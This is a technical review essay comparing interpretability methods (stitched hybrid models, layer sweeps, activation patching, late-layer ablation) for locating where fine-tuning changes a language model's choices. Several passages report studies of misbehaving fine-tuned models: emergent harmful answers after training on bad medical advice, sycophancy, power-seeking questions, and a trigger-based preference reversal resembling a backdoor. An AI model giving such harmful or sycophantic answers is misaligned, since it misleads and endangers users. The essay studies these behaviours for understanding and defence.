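Zhou's *Same Targets, Different Computation* gets around the lens by combining the lower layers of one model with the upper layers of the other. The researcher picks a boundary, such as layer 19 of 32. Let $U$ be the state at that boundary, meaning the residual-stream vectors at every token position, and let $L$ be the layers above it. Each can come from the original model ($o$) or the edited one ($e$), which gives four combinations. For each, the researcher measures the final margin $Y$, here in favour of the new option:

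$$Y(U,L)=\mathrm{logit}_{U,L}(\text{new})-\mathrm{logit}_{U,L}(\text{old})$$

Replacing the original's late layers with the edited model's has one effect on the original state and another on the edited state:

$$\Delta_o=Y(U_o,L_e)-Y(U_o,L_o)$$

$$\Delta_e=Y(U_e,L_e)-Y(U_e,L_o)$$

The interaction is $C=\Delta_e-\Delta_o$. If $C$ is positive, the new late layers work better on the state their own model produced.

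The table shows four invented edits, with positive numbers favouring the kayak. In each, the original model prefers the horse by 3 and the edited model prefers the kayak by 3, so the four edits produce identical outputs.

| Early state | Late layers | Late override | Mid-layer rewrite | Both parts needed | Either part enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Original | Edited | 3 | −3 | −2 | 2 |
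| Edited | Original | −3 | 3 | −2 | 2 |
| Edited | Edited | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| $\Delta_o$ | | 6 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| $\Delta_e$ | | 6 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| $C$ | | 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

In the second row, the new late layers run on the old state. If the output is the kayak, they are sufficient to produce the new choice from that state. In the third row, the old late layers run on the new state. If the output is the horse, the new late layers are necessary for the edit. If it is the kayak, the earlier layers had already prepared the new choice in a form the old late layers could use, regardless of what the lens showed at the boundary.

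Neither row is enough alone. The old late layers also recover the horse when the edit depends on both the early and late layers, for instance because the new early layers produce a signal that only the new late layers can use. The interaction is zero for both a pure override and a pure rewrite, so it has to be reported together with $\Delta_o$.

Zhou built the hybrids so that all four combinations process the same tokens and use the same final normalisation and unembedding. The late layers recompute their attention from the new vectors at every position, so no stored results from the other model remain. When Zhou copied a model's own state back into it, the logits did not change at all.

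### How portable are trained late layers?

Zhou tested models fine-tuned for mathematics, instruction following and other purposes, not models with edited preferences. Each fine-tuned model and its base model generated text from the same prompt until they first predicted different next tokens. Zhou treated the fine-tuned model's token as the new option and the base model's token as the old one.

OpenMath2 is a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on mathematics. On maths prompts, its late layers raised the margin by 3.43 logits when given the base model's state and by 3.28 when given its own. The interaction of −0.15 was indistinguishable from zero. So OpenMath2's late layers can raise the margin without the changes that training made below layer 19. A late override requires the late layers to be sufficient in this way, but Zhou does not report whether the base model's late layers bring back the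 old token when given OpenMath2's state.

Instruction tuning gave a different result. Averaged over five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, the tuned late layers added 2.44 logits when the earlier layers were also tuned, and 0.76, less than a third as much, when the earlier layers came from the base model. The interaction, which is the difference between these two effects, was positive in every pair, from 1.25 logits in Llama to 2.53 in Mistral.

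Zhou also counted how often the late layers changed the top-ranked token in these five pairs. On the base state, the instruction-tuned late layers moved the instruction-tuned model's token to the top in 22% of cases. On the instruction-tuned state, replacing the base late layers with the instruction-tuned ones changed the top token in 53% of cases, so the base late layers must already have ranked the instruction-tuned model's token first in the other 47%. The instruction-tuned state was therefore enough to produce that token more often than the instruction-tuned late layers were. In at least roughly three in ten cases, neither was enough without the other.

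Across seven fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, tested on the same 1,400 prompts, the interaction ranged from −0.54 for OpenMath2 to 2.20 for the final version of Tulu, an open instruction-tuned model. Tulu's developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training, and the interaction rose from 0.46 after supervised fine-tuning to 1.73 after DPO and 2.20 after reinforcement learning. This might mean that DPO makes the late layers depend more on the earlier ones, but the three figures do not isolate the effect of DPO because each checkpoint first disagrees with the base model at different tokens.

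Further training does not always create such a dependence. When Zhou continued training the base model on code or biomedical text, the interactions on the same 1,400 prompts were −0.002 and 0.018, respectively. On biomedical prompts, the biomedical model's interaction rose to 0.28. A researcher studying an edited preference should therefore test the flipped pairs, because the interaction could be too small to notice on prompts about other subjects.

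### Changing only the cue

Released models differ in their data, training method and history, so Zhou also ran an experiment that varied only how the prompt specified the answer's format. Two copies of a base model learned to answer short problems in four formats: plain text, JSON, XML or with the answer reversed. One copy received ordinary instructions for the format, while the other received a meaningless code, such as "DAX", which it had to learn to associate with a format. Both copies trained on the same problems and target responses for the same number of steps.

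Both copies used the requested format at least 99.8% of the time on new problems. But the interaction was 5.56 logits higher with the codes than with ordinary instructions in Qwen3-4B, and 4.18 logits higher in Llama-3.1-8B. The difference was positive for all three random seeds in both models, ranging from 2.1 to 9.5 logits.

Some difference is expected because the base model's early layers have never learned what "DAX" means, so their output contains little that the new late layers can use. With an ordinary instruction, the early layers may already represent the request for JSON in a usable form. Still, the experiment shows that two edits with the same outputs can differ considerably in how much they depend on changes to the early layers and how much on changes to the late ones.

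The absolute values are harder to interpret. In Llama, five of the six interactions were negative, including all three with ordinary instructions, which ranged from −3.8 to −6.2. Zhou also had to change the analysis before pooling the results, because the token chosen as the target's rival usually differed between the two copies. A version that used only the target's logit gave a smaller difference in Qwen (2.15, 95% interval 0.06 to 5.05) and almost the same difference as before in Llama (4.13).

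Most preference edits use ordinary questions like "which would you prefer?", so they resemble the version with ordinary instructions. A model trained to reverse its preferences whenever a meaningless trigger appears would be closer to the version with codes, and its late layers might depend more on the new early layers.

### Can we trust a hybrid model?

A hybrid might behave strangely because its two halves don't fit together. For example, fine-tuning could have rotated the vectors at the boundary, so that the new late layers would process the old state incorrectly even if it contained all the necessary information. Zhou tested this in the five instruction-tuned pairs by fitting a rotation between the two models' vectors on half of the prompts and applying it to the rest. The interaction hardly changed (1.609 before, 1.615 after). Using the base model's unembedding instead of the fine-tuned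 model's for all four combinations also made little difference (1.70 against 1.68).

The choice of boundary affected the interaction more. The average interaction was largest (1.80) with the boundary at 50% of the model's depth and fell to 0.34 when only the final layer was above the boundary, but the interaction was positive at every boundary in all five pairs.

The interaction was 56% as large at randomly chosen later disagreements as at the first one. When Zhou scored the same two tokens at a point before the models disagreed, it was only 3% as large, so the result is unlikely to come merely from labelling one token "new" and the other "old". The interaction was also positive on text that each model had written by itself, and over continuations of up to eight tokens. No hybrid wrote a whole answer freely in these checks, so the test measures only local choices between tokens.

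Laubrock found clearer signs of trouble in hybrids built to study the authorship judgments mentioned earlier. A score of 0 means a model's answers don't separate human from AI texts, and a negative score means they rank the texts backwards. The base version of Apertus, an open model with 32 layers, scored 0.43 on textbook summaries, and the fine-tuned version scored −0.04.

A hybrid with the base model's first eight layers and the fine-tuned model's other 24 scored 0.59, so the fine-tuned late layers did not reproduce the effect of training. In the opposite hybrid, the fine-tuned early layers carried the change into the base model's late layers, but the score of −0.50 was far below that of either the base or the fine-tuned model. This hybrid also gave the two answer words a combined probability of only 39%, compared with 68% in the base model and 83% in the fine-tuned one.

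In total, 6 of 18 Apertus hybrids and 4 of 18 hybrids of another model, OLMo 2, fell reliably outside the range of their parents. On a factual task that training had barely affected, only one of 28 hybrids did. Stitching two models together evidently doesn't disrupt every judgment. But the models did much better than chance on the factual task, and small disturbances matter more when answers are close to chance. An edited preference is therefore easier to study on pairs where both models have large margins than on pairs where either margin is close to zero.

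*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, records each component's activations in normal runs and flags a patched activation that lies far outside that component's usual range. If the patch also has a large effect, the library marks that effect as possibly spurious. The same check could be run on a hybrid's late layers.

### Moving the boundary

Repeating the test at every layer can narrow down where an edit takes effect. Let $P(l)$ be the margin when the first $l$ layers come from the edited model and the rest from the original. If training left the embedding and unembedding unchanged, $P(0)$ is the original model's margin and $P(N)$ is the edited model's, where $N$ is the number of layers. The total change is the sum of the steps between them:

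$$P(N)-P(0)=\sum_{l=1}^{N}\left[P(l)-P(l-1)\right]$$

Copying the edited model's whole state into the original at layer 20 gives the hybrid $P(20)$. If it chooses the kayak, the changes in layers 1 to 20 are together enough to produce that choice. Comparing $P(19)$ with $P(20)$ shows what the change to layer 20 adds, because the two hybrids differ only in that layer's weights.

Even this step depends on the surrounding layers, which are new below and old above. Layer 20 can have a different effect in the reverse sequence, where the layers below are old and those above are new. The two sequences give a layer the same effect only if the interaction between lower and upper layers is the same at the boundaries just below and just above that layer.

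Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, ran both sequences on several kinds of trained behaviour. One case was a Qwen2.5-7B model that, after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 35% of the time. When they replaced its state at layer 10 of 28 with the original model's state, the rate fell to 4%, although the remaining 18 fine-tuned layers still ran. Random noise as large as the difference between the two states had no clear effect, so a general disturbance does not explain the fall.

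In the reverse hybrid, the original model produced the harmful answers only when most of its layers came from the fine-tuned model, so it would be wrong to conclude that the first ten layers contain the whole edit. At the boundaries in between, this edit resembles the case where both parts are needed. Sycophancy was similar. In two of the models tested, hybrids with the original late layers never reached the fine-tuned model's rate of sycophancy, however many fine-tuned layers came before them. But for questions about seeking power, which are closer to preferences, the two sequences passed the halfway point within about three layers of each other.

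A sharp change at one boundary can also come from an edit spread over many layers. In the chat version of Llama-2-7B, replacing any four neighbouring layers with the corresponding base-model layers left the rate of trained refusals at 94% or more, but replacing layers 3 to 10 lowered it to 33%. The refusals evidently depend on edits across many layers, with no small group being essential.

Sharma and Trivedi also trained their own models, using LoRA to teach Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to refuse harmful requests. They then looked for the first layer boundary at which substituting the original model's state undid at least half of the training's effect. In Llama it was between layers 12 and 20 of 32. In Qwen it was layer 26 of 28, and in some runs no boundary met the threshold. Qwen's last few layers could therefore maintain the trained behaviour when given the original model's state. This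 fits Deng's contrast between a late patch in Qwen and a mid-layer rewrite in Llama. However, Qwen's base model already refused 40% of the requests, compared with 4% for Llama's, so its original state may have contained much of what the late layers needed.

The boundary also depended on the training method. Training all of Llama's weights on the same data moved it to layer 30 or 31, or removed it, so a finding about a LoRA edit may not hold for a fully fine-tuned model.

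The base model's late layers may need only a small part of the fine-tuned model's activations. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), copying a fine-tuned model's layer-18 activations into the base model along 16 directions recovered about 91–94% of the fine-tuned model's performance, so the base model's later layers could use the change once it was present.

### Chaudhury's patching study

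Chaudhury's study of Llama-3.2-1B comes closer to studying preferences, and it appears to find a single decisive layer. Chaudhury took 80 pairs of replies from a dataset in which people had marked the better reply, and for each pair measured the log-probability of the better reply minus that of the worse one. This difference measures a preference between written replies rather than between outcomes.

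Chaudhury then copied the tuned model's activations into the base model, one layer at a time. Copying layers around layer 8 of 16 raised the difference in log-probability most, while copying early or late layers had little effect. Random noise had almost no effect either. Chaudhury concludes that preference tuning is localised in the middle of the model.

The small effect of the late layers is puzzling. If Chaudhury replaced the vectors at every token position, replacing them at the last layer should have reproduced the tuned model's result, apart from any change in the unembedding. A small effect there would mean that the two models hardly differed on this measure and the hybrid at layer 8 favoured the better replies more strongly than either of them. If Chaudhury replaced only some positions, the late effect could be small because the other positions still carried the base model's information.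 The paper does not state which positions were patched, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

Even a real peak at layer 8 would implicate the layers up to that point as a group, not layer 8 in particular. Copying in the opposite direction changed little, so there is no evidence that the new middle-layer state was necessary.

Chaudhury used a regression to predict the effect of patching from the distance between the two models' vectors at each layer. Only layer 8 had a non-zero weight, and it was negative (−0.18), so a larger difference at layer 8 went with a smaller gain from patching. We would expect the opposite if that difference carried the preference.

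It is also unclear what kind of training the study examined, because the main figure labels the tuned model as DPO while the methods section describes supervised fine-tuning. The study used one pair of models and 80 pairs of replies, so its result justifies little more than testing the middle layers of other models.

In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to separate the components where training made a change from those that pass it on. They copy the weights of a single attention head or neuron, rather than its activations, from a fine-tuned model into its base model, then measure how far this restores an internal direction associated with following instructions. Their results suggest that shallow components start the signal, heads in the middle layers gather and route it, and later components turn it into a response.

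This is another way late layers could express an early change. But Sun and colleagues measured the direction at one chosen layer, and weights above that layer cannot affect it, so their method could not have found a source in the last layers. For an edited preference, measuring the final margin between the two options would be better.

### Weakening and removing late layers

A simpler test needs only one model. Deng multiplied the output of each of the last 15% of layers by a factor $\alpha$:

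$$x^{l}=x^{l-1}+\alpha\left(\mathrm{Attn}^{l}+\mathrm{FFN}^{l}\right)$$

At $\alpha=1$ the model runs normally, and at $\alpha=0$ these layers add nothing. The reversals in Qwen2.5-7B occurred mainly on questions with a large mid-layer dip. In one task, 29.3% of the questions in the third with the largest dips reversed, compared with 3.4% in the third with the smallest. In Llama-3-8B, the figures were 6.7% and 0%.

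Deleting late layers gave results similar to compressing them. Deng deleted whole layers, 12.5% of the model's depth. In Qwen2.5-7B, the answers that reversed had an average dip of 1.22 before the deletion, compared with 0.43 for the rest. In Llama-3-8B, the averages were 1.94 and 0.62.

Questions with large dips might have small final margins, which any damage could reverse. Deng's tests with rounded weights suggest this isn't the whole explanation, because in those tests the final margin predicted which answers would change, but the dip hardly did.

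However, when Deng removed half of the feed-forward channels in middle layers, the reversals again occurred mainly on questions with large dips, in both Qwen and Llama. These questions may be sensitive to several kinds of structural damage, so a reversal after weakening the late layers is only moderate evidence that those layers had been correcting the middle ones.

Removing layers can also break the model's ability to answer at all. When Deng's models wrote their answers freely, reducing $\alpha$ to 0.35 barely affected their accuracy, but below that, accuracy fell to about 9%. A researcher should therefore lower $\alpha$ gradually and check whether the old choice returns while the model still answers control questions normally.

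Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of dismissing a component that matters, because later components may compensate when they disable it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes earlier work in which this happened. The problem is serious when researchers remove a single middle or late layer. It is less serious when they remove every layer from some point to the end, because no later layers remain to compensate.

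### The missing test on Deng's inverted models

Deng reports no test of this kind on the two models trained to reverse their answers, where it would be most useful. But removing the last 15% of layers, about four of the 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, might not be enough. The new answer had on average taken the lead by about layer 18, so it might well still be ahead after the removal even if Deng is right about the late patch. Removing the last ten layers could damage the model so much that the result would be impossible to interpret.

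Because Deng made both edits with LoRA, a researcher could instead switch off the changes above layer 18 and leave the rest on. The original late layers would then process the inverted model's state, as in the third row of the four-cell table. If Qwen learned a late patch, its original answers should return. The same test in Llama, at a similar relative depth, should leave the reversed answers in place.

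The researcher would then do the opposite, switching off the changes up to layer 18 and keeping those above it. If Qwen still reversed its answers, the later changes would be enough to cause the reversal, even when applied to the original model's state at layer 18. If the original answers returned in both tests, the edit would need both its early and its late parts, so "a late patch over an intact old preference" would describe it poorly.

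The same procedure would work for a LoRA edit that made a model prefer the kayak to the horse, provided that it included pairs on which the preference had not changed. If switching off the edit's changes to the late layers also disturbed the model's choices on those pairs, then seeing the model choose the horse again on the flipped pairs would be weak evidence that those changes caused the flip.
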